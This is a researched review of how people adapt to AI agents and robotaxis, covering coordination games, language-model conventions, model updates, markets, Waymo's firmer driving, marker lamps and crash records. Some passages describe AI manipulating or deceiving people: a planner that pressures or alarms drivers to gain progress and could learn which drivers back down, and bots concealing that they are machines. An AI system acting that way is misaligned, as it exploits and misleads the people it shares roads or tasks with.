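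Carroll and colleagues paired people with software agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and serve as many bowls of onion soup as they can. One agent had learned by playing with copies of itself, another by playing with a varied population of agents, and a third by practising with a model of human behaviour built from recordings of people cooking together. Sixty people recruited online each played with one of the three. Pairs with the third agent scored best in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of the others in the remaining two.

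The agents with human training had a smaller advantage with real people than with simulated ones, probably because real people adjusted to the awkward agents that lacked this training. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents without human training usually kept going round in one direction, bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, these agents always left the stove by the same route, and people learned to keep out of that corner. Carroll and colleagues observed these patterns but did not count how often they happened. The observations suggest that a team's score may not show which partner is adapting.

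Researchers have since trained agents with a wider range of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent that learned several conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored more on average with this agent than with an expert human partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played with agents from six training methods, and the method that varied both the partners and the kitchens performed best. Agents can therefore learn to do more of the adapting themselves, at least in small games.

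### A good score with a partner nobody wants

In a 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues, 29 people played Hanabi with two agents, Other-Play and SmartBot, without being told which was which. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer and uses common human conventions. The researchers expected people to do better with Other-Play and to prefer it. But scores did not differ significantly, and people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable.

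The players who did best with Other-Play also disliked it. Three players each scored 24 points in one game with it, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. After Other-Play ignored several hints, one participant complained: "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

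Experienced Hanabi players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Expertise in the game is largely knowing what a hint or a discard usually means. Other-Play's moves often meant something else, so experienced players had more habits to give up than novices did.

People don't object to learned agents as such. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) had 241 people play a card game with eight agents as partners, and some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with a method called off-belief learning. The simplest of these agents bases its play only on information from the game and doesn't assume that partners share a private code. Players could also press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. When they pressed it after the agent played a card,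 43% of the time the agent had played a card that the information it had showed would fail.

The team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated an agent (0.20, once the researchers left out an agent that chose its moves at random). The variety of an agent's actions correlated somewhat more strongly with ratings, at 0.30. These correlations are based on seven agents, so a single unusual one could change them considerably. The researchers also estimated that discarding a playable card one percentage point more often would lower an agent's rating by 9 points on the 35-point teamwork scale, but this is an extrapolation, because none of the seven did so more than about 0.5% of the time.

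### Language models that people can't quite meet halfway

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they might be expected to share people's conventions. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a picture game. One partner describes an abstract figure built from simple shapes, and the other picks it out from a grid of ten. They swap roles each turn and go through the grid five times. Two people usually settle on a short name for a figure, such as "the ice skater", and keep using it. The experiment compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 agents and mixed pairs, without telling participants whether their partner was a machine.

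| Pair | Correct picks, first time through | Correct picks, fifth time through |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% | 99% |
| A person and a GPT-5 agent | 54% | about 70% |

By the end, the agents understood each other almost perfectly, as copies of an agent do in Hanabi, though nobody had trained them together on this game. Their long geometric descriptions shortened only from 58 words to 56, while pairs of people went from 20 words to six. In mixed pairs, people often suggested short names that the agent didn't adopt. When the agent described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse wording that had worked than wording that had failed.

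Some of this was a matter of style. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use short analogies and shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners took it for a person. Accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below that of pairs of people. They conclude that partners also need to interpret the figures in similar ways. Current models may do better than GPT-5, but a newer model could still communicate better with copies of itself, which share its training, than with people.

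People may also be the ones who adapt when they and their partners can't talk. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026), 150 people played a version of the card game The Mind, each with a partner program that followed fixed rules. Both players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play them in ascending order without communicating, so their only information is how long the other waits. If the last card was 12 and the partner tends to wait half a second for each number above it, then after ten seconds of silence the partner probably holds nothing up to 32, and someone holding 33 should play.

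People learned to read the timing of partners that adjusted their own tempo. Between the first and last thirds of their cards, players' error rate fell from 18.8% to 12.6% with one such program and from 14.6% to 10.7% with another, while the programs' own error rates hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than people from the start but improved less, from 9.5% to 9.4% and from 10.0% to 7.2% with the same two programs. People also seemed to change strategy to suit the partner. They drew conclusions from the silence of the more sophisticated programs, but with a program that played at random they were more likely to wait about the same time whatever the cards. The language models mostly kept to one strategy with every partner.

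*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that groups of people improved more reliably over repeated coordination games than groups of language models did. If this holds when people work with agents, their joint performance will improve mainly because the person learns, and the person will have to start again whenever the agent changes.

An agent's behaviour can't explain all of the difficulty people have in working with it. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams that believed they had an AI teammate did worse than all-human teams, although a human expert was secretly controlling the "AI". The gap was not significant on easy tasks. As in a Wizard-of-Oz study on the road, the team's belief seems to have affected its performance, though the hidden expert may also have behaved differently while pretending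 to be an AI.

### When the agent improves and the team gets worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of an imaginary doctor to show how a software update can cause problems for its users. The doctor uses software that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital, and learns over a year that she can trust it about elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so her trust is now misplaced.

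To test this, the team paid online workers to sort 150 objects as defective or not with the help of an AI called Marvin. Workers couldn't learn to judge the objects by eye, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, for example whenever an object was a blue square. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Workers could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, which took time and earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time until halfway through, when an update raised this to 85%.

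Suppose that before the update Marvin is wrong about 20 objects in every 100, all of them blue squares. A player who has noticed this accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. After the update Marvin is wrong about 15 in every 100, and either all of them are blue squares or none are.

| Per 100 objects | Player keeps the old habits | Player has learned the new pattern | Player accepts everything |
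|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.00 |
| After, mistakes only on blue squares | $3.20 | $3.40 | $1.00 |
| After, mistakes only on other objects | $0.20 | $3.40 | $1.00 |

In the last row, the player with the old habits accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, gaining $2.60 and losing $2.40, for a net of 20 cents. Someone who had learned nothing and accepted every recommendation would earn five times as much. Each object judged by the old habits costs the experienced player three cents, and after relearning, the player gains a fifth of a cent per object from the better model. The player therefore needs 15 objects after relearning to make up for each one judged by the old habits.

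The workers' results had the same pattern. An update to Marvin that introduced no new mistakes raised the team's performance. An equally accurate update that introduced new mistakes lowered it below that of teams whose Marvin never improved.

Bansal and colleagues propose measuring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the example this is 65 out of 80, or 81%. When they retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, it became clearly more accurate, but its compatibility was only 40%. A mature product would probably change less, since its earlier version would have learned from far more data. The team also showed that developers can penalise new mistakes during training and gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy.

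The same could happen to a programmer who has learned to check a coding agent's database queries but not its handling of dates, if a new model gets the queries right and the dates wrong. An employer could look for this by counting the faulty changes that reviewers approve just before and after a new model arrives, separately for long-standing users and newcomers. The effect might be small. Bansal's team found that people learn simple, consistent patterns of mistakes more easily than complicated or random ones, so users of an agent whose mistakes follow no clear pattern have less knowledge that a new model could make outdated.

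Players who worked with Marvin got feedback after every object and could stop accepting its recommendations, but people who share a street with a newly updated robotaxi don't have that option.

### Groups that share a risk

People who have to reach a target together with agents must also judge how much the agents will contribute. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used a game that is a simple model of problems such as climate change. Each of six players starts with 40 units of money and pays 0, 2 or 4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything. The group reaches the target exactly if each player pays 2 units a round, but anyone who pays less comes out ahead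 if the others make up the difference.

Eight of 12 all-human groups reached the target, as did 11 of 16 hybrid groups, in which three of the six members were agents. People had programmed these agents in an earlier part of the experiment, and the agents came from groups that had succeeded. Players in the hybrid groups did not know which members were agents. With so few groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in success rates.

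In the hybrid groups that succeeded, people paid in more and did so earlier. They wrongly believed that the agents were contributing less than people. They may have paid early because they expected to have to make up for the agents, though the experiment doesn't show that this belief caused the payments.

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *The art of compensation*, explored the same idea in a computer model, with simulated individuals who copy whatever behaviour pays best. In a simpler version of the game, three of six players must each give up a tenth of their money, or everyone risks losing everything. Paying is worthwhile only when the chance that it makes the difference between success and failure is greater than

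0.1/r,

where r is the risk of losing everything. At a risk of 90% that chance has to exceed 11%, and at 20% it has to exceed a half.

Now suppose the group has three people and three agents, and that the agents either all pay, with probability p, or all refuse. One person's payment matters only if the agents refuse and both other people pay, which has probability (1 − p)q² if each of those people pays with probability q. At 90% risk, when the agents pay half the time, paying is worthwhile if each of the other two people is more than 47% likely to pay. That threshold rises to about 75% when the agents pay 80% of the time. When the agents pay 90% of the time, nobody gains by paying, even though the group will lose its money in about one game in eleven if none of the people pay.

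In the simulations too, people contributed when the agents gave little and stopped when the agents gave a lot. Groups did worst when the agents gave a moderate amount, because the simulated people cut back before the agents were reliable enough to manage alone. The model isn't evidence of how real people behave, but it gives a reason to be careful about adding dependable agents to a group that was coping without them.

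### Traders who think an algorithm may be in the market

Traders respond to what they think others will pay, so even the possibility that algorithms are trading can change prices. *Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2018) varied only whether traders believed algorithms might be trading. In the design, described in their 2015 working paper, six people trade an asset for 15 one-minute rounds. Each round, the asset pays its holder 0, 8, 28 or 60 units with equal probability, which is 24 on average. It is therefore worth 15 × 24 = 360 at the start and 24 less after each round. Everyone has a printed table of these values, yet in experiments like this the price often climbs far above the true value and then crashes near the end.

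A third of the 216 participants knew that everyone in their market was human. The rest knew only that an algorithm might be trading, and for half of them one was. In markets with only human traders, bubbles were clearly smaller when participants thought an algorithm might be present than when they knew there was none, with 12 markets in each condition.

A likely reason bubbles shrank when people expected algorithmic traders is that people buy an overpriced asset hoping to sell it to somebody more foolish, and they don't expect an algorithm to be that buyer. In an earlier experiment that Farjam and Kirchkamp cite, bubbles also shrank when traders learned that everyone else had answered the same questions about how the market works. But Farjam and Kirchkamp showed all their participants a word cloud of what other people thought algorithmic traders were like, so their result may depend partly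 on that description.

Later results disagree. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) found that telling participants that robots might be present had no effect on how close prices stayed to the asset's true value. *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. In its experiment, participants could launch, stop and replace trading robots while also trading by hand. According to the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets with only manual trading, and the early rounds had sudden crashes and price surges that did not occur without robots. People may trade more carefully when they expect a disciplined algorithm, but if they control the robots, they can build their own optimism into them.

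### When unpredictability helps

So far, agents whose behaviour people couldn't interpret have made joint work harder. But Shirado and Christakis (2017) found that bots acting with a little randomness helped groups of people coordinate. To see how this can work, suppose four people stand in a row, and each has to choose red or green so that nobody matches a neighbour. They have chosen red, green, green, red, so the two in the middle clash. If the second person switches to red, he gains nothing, because he then clashes with the first. The third person is in the same position, and the two at the ends have no reason to switch. Everyone may reasonably stay put, which leaves the group stuck.

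A bot in second place could occasionally pick a colour at random. When it happens to switch to red, the row is no better at first, but the first person now has a clash, which they can fix by changing to green. The row becomes green, red, green, red, which solves the problem.

This works only with a small amount of randomness. A bot that picks at random on every turn will be wrong half the time and keep undoing the solution, while one that picks at random on one turn in ten will be wrong on about one turn in 20. The Hanabi experiments with 241 people are consistent with this limit. People rated agents somewhat higher when their actions were more varied, but gave the lowest ratings to the agent that played entirely at random.

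Randomness also helps only when mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. The bot's wrong colour hurts nobody, everyone nearby can see it, and the next move can correct it. Randomness doesn't help a group that has already found a good arrangement, or one whose members need to plan several steps around the agent, as in The Mind. In a contest, an agent may need to be unpredictable to the other side. If a trading program always sells at the same minute, others can sell just before it.

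Bots can increase cooperation in a group by changing who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a game in which they chose whether to contribute to their neighbours' benefit. Cooperation in this game usually declines over time, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% in groups where bots changed the connections between players, using only what they could observe nearby. The players still chose freely whether to cooperate.

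## Design choices: how firmly to act and whether to show that a machine is in control

A robotaxi can't risk choosing wrongly around a pedestrian one time in twenty, as a bot can in a colour-matching game, but its designers still have to decide how often it should insist on going first. They also have to decide whether to tell people that software is driving, and whether the car should plan around the reactions it provokes. People around the car will learn the designers' choices and adjust to them.

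### Waymo's firmer driving

For years, Waymo's cars were among the most polite on San Francisco's roads, and would wait if they reached a stop sign at the same moment as another car. Bindley (2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*) reported in The Wall Street Journal that the company had changed this on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in such a busy city, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He defended crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck by saying that drivers also mustn't obstruct traffic.

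Some passengers prefer the new style. One San Francisco resident, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, used to avoid them for trips downtown. One had kept her waiting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. She now thinks they drive downtown at least as well as an Uber driver does, though they sometimes pass other cars closer than she expects.

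People outside the cars were less happy. Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk in front of a Waymo when it began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. It startled him, and he guessed correctly that Waymo had changed the software. Police in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over, but California law at the time gave them no way to cite a car without a driver. Another resident, Cossette Drossler, doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo that stops completely at an empty corner, yet doesn't quite trust one to judge when rolling through is safe. (Waymo says that it designs its cars to stop fully.)

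Drossler's mixed feelings are reasonable. A car that drives more like local drivers should surprise the driver behind it less often, but the change also surprises people who were used to the old behaviour, as it did Schreiber.

Nobody has published data that show the effect of the change. Waymo told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that figure combines the cautious years with the firmer months. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* cites 92% fewer bodily injury claims, but that figure also compares Waymo with human drivers, not with its own earlier driving. Waymo could use its logs to measure the effect by counting how often people merged or stepped out close in front of its cars, on the same streets at the same hours, before and after the update.

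### Threats that a careful car can't carry out

In the crossing game, with a loss L of 1000 and a gain G of 1, the pedestrian stays on the kerb only if the car fails to stop at least about once in a thousand times. No company could defend running cars that fail to stop that often. A car can still creep forward or brake late to suggest that it might not stop, but pedestrians who step out anyway learn that it always does.

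How long this takes depends on what they have to lose. Suppose somebody starts out knowing nothing about robotaxis and has seen them stop on all n occasions so far. A standard estimate of the chance that the next one will stop, Laplace's rule of succession, is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Stepping out is worthwhile once this exceeds L/(G + L), which works out as

n > L/G − 1.

The pedestrian above would therefore need to see a thousand stops, which would take about eight months at four a day. A driver who risks only a scraped door, a loss of perhaps 20 times the gain, would need to see 20 stops. Both would learn sooner if they also watched other people and read about the cars.

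An AV can be firm with another car without threatening a collision, because a driver who meets resistance can drop back. If nosing into a gap saves the driver five seconds when the AV gives way and loses five when it holds its line, the driver gains time on average unless the AV holds its line at least half the time. But if it does so at random, half the time is also the rate at which its response is hardest to predict, and some drivers will drop back too late.

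A fixed rule is easier to accept. The AV could keep going while the other car is still outside its lane and give way once any part of that car is inside. Drivers would learn this too, and the pushy ones would put a wheel over the lane marking sooner. Designers can change when the AV gives way, but an AV that puts avoiding a crash first has to give way at some point.

Firm driving therefore seems easiest to justify where it settles which vehicle goes first and there is time to spare, as at a four-way stop. The risks are larger with pedestrians, and firm driving may only teach them to step out more boldly.

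### What disclosure costs in a game

People would find it harder to exploit a machine they took for a person. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), measured what a program gains by passing as human. They had 698 people, recruited online, play at least 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with either another person or a program called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes persistent defection. The researchers told about half of the players the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite, to separate the effect of the partner's play from that of the label.

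Across all labels, people cooperated in 46% of their decisions with the program S++ and 41% with other people, mainly because cooperation between people declined over time while cooperation with the program stayed steady. But players cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. When S++ was honestly labelled as a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. It matched human partners only late in the game, after cooperation between people had declined.

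The label made no significant difference in the first round. A difference appeared in the second, whether the partner had just cooperated or defected, so people seem to have started out nearly as willing to cooperate with a bot as with a human but to have responded less generously to what it did. Telling a further 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human had no effect.

S++ also adjusted to the people it played. It keeps a running estimate of its payoff, and as this falls it becomes less likely to work towards mutual cooperation. The estimate fell over the 50 rounds, and fell further when players knew they were playing a machine. Karpus and colleagues had worried about this kind of feedback, in which people treat a machine worse and it learns to offer them less.

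The experiment used a single algorithm that didn't communicate in words, and later work suggests that disclosing a machine doesn't always reduce cooperation. Students cooperated with the fair GPT-4 agents about as much as with one another, even when they knew which was which. Designers may therefore be able to make machines behave better instead of concealing what they are. Concealment also raises an ethical problem. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people concerned would have to agree to it as a general policy, because a machine can't ask someone's permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine.

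On the road, hiding that a machine is in control can also lead other drivers to misjudge what a car will do. A driver who mistakes an AV for a human-driven car may wait for a wave that never comes, or expect it to roll through a stop sign, whereas a player who mistakes a bot for a person loses only some points.

### Marker lamps

People can recognise a Waymo by the sensors on its roof. Whether to disclose automation is more of an open question for ordinary-looking cars that are driven sometimes by a person and sometimes by software. For these cars, engineers have developed the *marker lamp*, a steady blue-green light that comes on while the software is driving. Unlike external signals that a car will yield, the lamp shows who is in control but not what the car will do next.

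On 23 October 2026 NHTSA proposed allowing cars nationwide to carry cyan lamps that show when they are driving themselves. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, explains that a carmaker could fit four to eight of them, at least 15 inches above the ground. They would light up only when nobody in the car has to watch the road, and go out as soon as somebody does. They would be optional. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) adds that the agency has not quantified the safety benefit and says it lacks the information to require the lamps on every automated vehicle. The design draws on SAE International's standard *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), first published in 2019.

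Mercedes-Benz has gone furthest in using lamps that show when a car is driving itself. According to Electronic Design's *How to Tell When a Mercedes-Benz Vehicle is Driving Itself*, California gave the company a permit for test cars, initially for two years, while Nevada's permit covers its 2026 production models until the state changes the law. Mercedes-Benz's *Automated driving in Germany* (2025) announces approval to use the lamps throughout Germany until July 2028, for testing only. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, shows similar lamps on a Chinese robotaxi, though its writer didn't know whether they stay lit when a person drives. If they did, other road users couldn't tell from the lamps whether the car was driving itself.

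ADAC (2025), Germany's largest motoring club, makes the most practical case for the lamps. It points out that drivers who gesture to settle who goes first, at a busy junction or where a road narrows, can't count on an answer from an automated car. The person in its driver's seat may even wave somebody through without having any influence on what the car does. With a lamp, others would know not to expect an answer, and police could see whether the person behind the wheel is allowed to do something else. *ADS marker lamps* (2026), on the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a proposal to UN regulators which also argues that the lamps would make it easier for emergency vehicles to get through.

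GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48* summarises a position paper which argues that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit from the lamps, and that they could help people find automated vehicles to attack or rob of their cargo. The paper also warns of fake lamps, which a driver could presumably fit to look entitled to use a phone. HERE's *Debate worth having* raises a different objection, that a label might suggest that other drivers are responsible for avoiding the car. HERE also reports a survey of experts in which nearly half wanted automated cars to carry identification and almost a third did not.

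Governments have also taken different positions on the lamps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France supported them at a UN session, the United Kingdom reserved its position, and experts discussed a switch to turn them off in countries that don't allow them. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a working draft of a UN regulation includes a tentative line that would let countries ban them.

There is little real-road evidence on the lamps, and it comes from the company that wants to sell them. *ADS Marker Lamps* reports that Mercedes-Benz ran a fleet fitted with the lamps on public roads in the United States and Germany, and that they neither impeded traffic nor caused unnecessary risk. Other drivers who met these cars had probably never seen the light before, so they can't have learned to take advantage of it.

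In Reddy's junction experiment, the AVs' driving style affected the gaps that drivers accepted only when drivers could recognise the AVs. This suggests that a lamp identifying a car as automated lets people apply whatever they already know about such cars. If those cars always give way, the lamp will show drivers where to push in, so carmakers and regulators should decide on labelling and firmness together.

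### Planning around other people's reactions

A cautious AV usually predicts where everybody else will go and then keeps out of the way. In 2016 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed a planner that also works out how other drivers will respond to the AV itself. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, call it one of the most influential designs of its kind. It works like this:

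1. Engineers record people driving and infer what they seem to care about, such as keeping their speed and avoiding other cars. They turn this into a formula that scores any situation from the driver's point of view.
2. The AV considers a manoeuvre for the next moment.
3. It calculates which response to that manoeuvre would score best for the other driver, and assumes that the driver will choose it.
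4. It scores the result with its own formula, which covers its progress and safety.
5. It repeats this for other manoeuvres, begins the best one, and then plans again from the new position.

If a is the AV's manoeuvre and h(a) is the driver's best response to it, the AV chooses the a that maximises

R(a, h(a)),

where R is the AV's own score. An ordinary planner uses a fixed prediction in place of h(a).

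In this example, an AV is stuck behind a truck while a car approaches in the next lane. The costs below are invented, and lower is better.

| The AV's choice | Driver's cost of keeping speed | Driver's cost of easing off | Predicted response | AV's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 0 | 2 | Keeps speed | 5 |
| Pull out in front | 1,000 | 2 | Eases off | 1 |

The AV pulls out because it predicts that the driver will slow down. If its planner predicted that the driver would keep going regardless, it would wait to avoid a crash.

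Whether the AV should pull out now depends on how accurately it can predict the driver's reaction. Suppose the driver has a probability m of looking at a phone and not reacting, and that the AV also loses 1,000 in a crash. The expected loss from pulling out is then (1 − m) × 1 + m × 1,000, which is less than 5 only if m is below 0.4%, or one driver in 250, so a model that is right about 99 drivers in 100 isn't accurate enough for this manoeuvre.

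Sadigh's AV used tactics that nobody had programmed. It pulled in front of people to make them slow down, and at an intersection it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. Scarì and colleagues report that the test involved eight people in a simulator with a view from above. The analysis consisted mostly of inspecting averaged paths by eye, along with a count of who yielded. A more thorough later study of another planner had 24 people and recorded their brain activity, but each person met the planner only three times.

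Researchers have tested many of these planners only on simulated drivers. Scarì and colleagues warn that the simple models common in such tests misrepresent how people drive. If the simulated driver is built on the same assumptions as the planner, a good result shows only that the planner works with people who behave as its designers expected.

Scarì's team therefore proposed a framework that scores a planner on its effect on the driver, how the driver perceives it, how much effort it demands, and how well it completes the task. They tested it on an adapted version of Sadigh's planner with 20 people, mostly students and researchers at their university in Delft. Pairs of participants wore virtual-reality headsets and drove towards a motorway merge, one on the motorway and one on the ramp. In half the trials, an AV secretly replaced the other participant.

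There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the AV and three in 400 with a person. The team found that this difference wasn't statistically significant and concluded that the AV didn't significantly increase the risk. But if each of the 14 collisions had been equally likely to happen with the AV or with the person, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The study was too small to rule out a real increase, and its result should worry designers more than it reassures them.

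The other measures were clearly worse for the AV. Participants spent significantly more time looking at it, which the team treats as a sign of mental effort, and they felt safe less often after merging near it. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that some cars drove differently, although nobody had told them about AVs. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". The AV may have done worse partly because the researchers had to retune its planner for their simulator. The headsets also showed no rear-view mirrors.

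Of the 13 who noticed a difference, seven said they became more cautious and five said they took the initiative, for example by getting ahead of the AV. Participants coming from the ramp also merged in front of the AV less often than in front of a human driver. This would be a success if measured by the AV's progress, even though the drivers may have held back because they couldn't tell what it would do. A planner that learned from such encounters could learn to alarm other drivers because doing so helps it make progress.

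People influence each other in traffic all the time, and few mind a driver who edges forward to ask for a gap. But influence starts to look like manipulation when an AV treats the other driver's reaction purely as a means to its own progress, as Sadigh's formula allows. A fleet could also learn from millions of encounters which drivers back down, and these would probably include learners and nervous drivers. Designers can include the other driver's delay and discomfort in the AV's score, but they then have to decide how to weigh that driver's time against the passenger's.

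The model of the driver will also go out of date, because engineers fit it to people who have not yet met the AV, and those people then change how they drive in response to the AV. Some may learn that an AV pulls out only when it predicts they will brake, and speed up to keep it behind the truck. The published tests are too short to show this, and they took place in simulators.

### Fines, cameras and fleets

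A city could penalise people who exploit the machine instead of making the machine firmer. In the crossing game, stepping out stops being worthwhile once the expected fine equals the value of the time saved. At $36 an hour, saving ten seconds is worth ten cents, so a $100 fine would be enough if police caught one offender in a thousand. Robotaxi cameras record everyone who obstructs the vehicle, which could make that rate achievable.

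However, the law could apply to only some of this behaviour. A pedestrian who walks out at a crosswalk, or at any corner in Colorado, usually has the right of way, and a driver who merges into a gap left by an AV is normally doing nothing illegal. Prosecutors in Denver doubted that even months of blocking and egging Waymos was a crime. Someone who blocks a car for publicity or out of spite isn't weighing up ten cents either. The evidence on whether penalties change how people treat machines comes from games like those of Makovi and colleagues, in which players could punish one another.

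Using robotaxis for enforcement would also turn the fleet into a surveillance system. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, warns about companies using or sharing their sensor data for purposes other than driving, and considers restricting this. A city that wanted the footage to fine pedestrians would have to argue for allowing such sharing.

The article also notes that regulators can impose rules on a few fleet owners more easily than on millions of drivers. This includes rules about how firmly cars act. A state could require a company to announce when it makes its cars more assertive, and to report how often they brake hard for people in front of them in the months before and after the change.

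## What crash records show about safety, and what they miss

American companies have to report their AVs' crashes to the federal government, but not how far the cars drive or how hard they brake. Crash reports are therefore the main public evidence on whether mixed traffic has become more dangerous as people adapt to AVs. Their advantage over the experiments is that they reflect how everything people do around robotaxis, including cutting in, hanging back and staring, affects collisions with the cars.

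### The cars that other drivers kept hitting

California has collected crash reports from companies testing AVs since 2014, and for years these covered every collision, however minor. In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) reviewed 256 of these reports, covering crashes up to March 2020. Another vehicle had hit the AV from behind in 73% of the crashes in autonomous mode, while rear-end collisions make up about a third of all American crashes.

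The share of AV crashes in which someone else hits the AV can't show that AVs provoke people into hitting them. A driver who never hit anybody would still occasionally be hit, and those crashes would make up 100% of hers. So Goodall compared rates per mile. For human drivers, he used a study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers, which also recorded the small bumps that nobody reports to the police.

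| Vehicles | Times hit from behind per million miles | Range consistent with chance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All AVs on test in California | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Cruise, mostly in central San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Waymo, mostly in suburban Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human drivers, all places | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
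| Human drivers, dense urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |

The rate was also higher, at nearly five times the human rate. Much of the difference came from where the companies tested. The gap between Waymo's rate and that of people driving in business areas is small enough that it could be due to chance. Cruise's gap is too large for that, but the human figure for dense urban areas rests on about five crashes, and few American streets are as crowded as those in central San Francisco, where Cruise tested.

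Moving AVs were struck from behind about as often as people driving in similar areas (8.4 times per million miles, against 6.5 in business areas and 6.9 in urban ones). Stopped AVs were struck much more often than stopped human drivers (8.9 times per million miles, against 1.8 in business areas and zero in urban ones). Goodall inferred that when and where AVs stopped was more likely to be the cause than how sharply they braked. That is plausible where locals roll through stop signs. But a car that brakes hard and stops a second before the impact also counts as stopped, so the figures don't rule out sudden braking as a cause. Most of these crashes happened at low speed and did little damage.

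### The present record

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has since made the most careful outside comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with federal reports on AV crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and events that weren't crashes, which left 736. They read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and how well known the company was. About 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

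Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so only Waymo has a rate. Over 50 million driverless miles on ordinary streets, it compares with human drivers in the same areas as follows:

| Police-reportable crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Ran into the car ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| Another car ran into it from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |

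The last two rows explain most of the early puzzle. Suppose that human drivers run into another car once per million miles, and that somebody runs into them equally often, as must be roughly true when every such crash has one of each. Cuts of 91% and 40% leave 0.09 and 0.6. The total falls from 2 to 0.69, while the share in which the car is the victim rises from 50% to

0.6/(0.6 + 0.09) = 87%.

So a fleet can be safer in both respects and still appear to attract careless drivers. The real counts fit this pattern, since the other vehicle hit the fleet's vehicle in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle crashes of this kind.

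Shares for the whole industry look similar. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, a presentation for NHTSA, sorted 1,493 AV crashes reported between July 2021 and June 2025. Rear-end crashes were 31% of those involving cars and other light vehicles, and the AV was in front in 97% of them. The AV was also the victim in 94% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. In a companion presentation, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, Espeland (2026) reports that the AV was the victim in 95% of crashes in which a vehicle was reversing. The presentation also includes cases in which a robotaxi passenger opened a door into a passing car. Espeland states that the presentation makes no safety claims, which is right, because none of these percentages accounts for miles driven.

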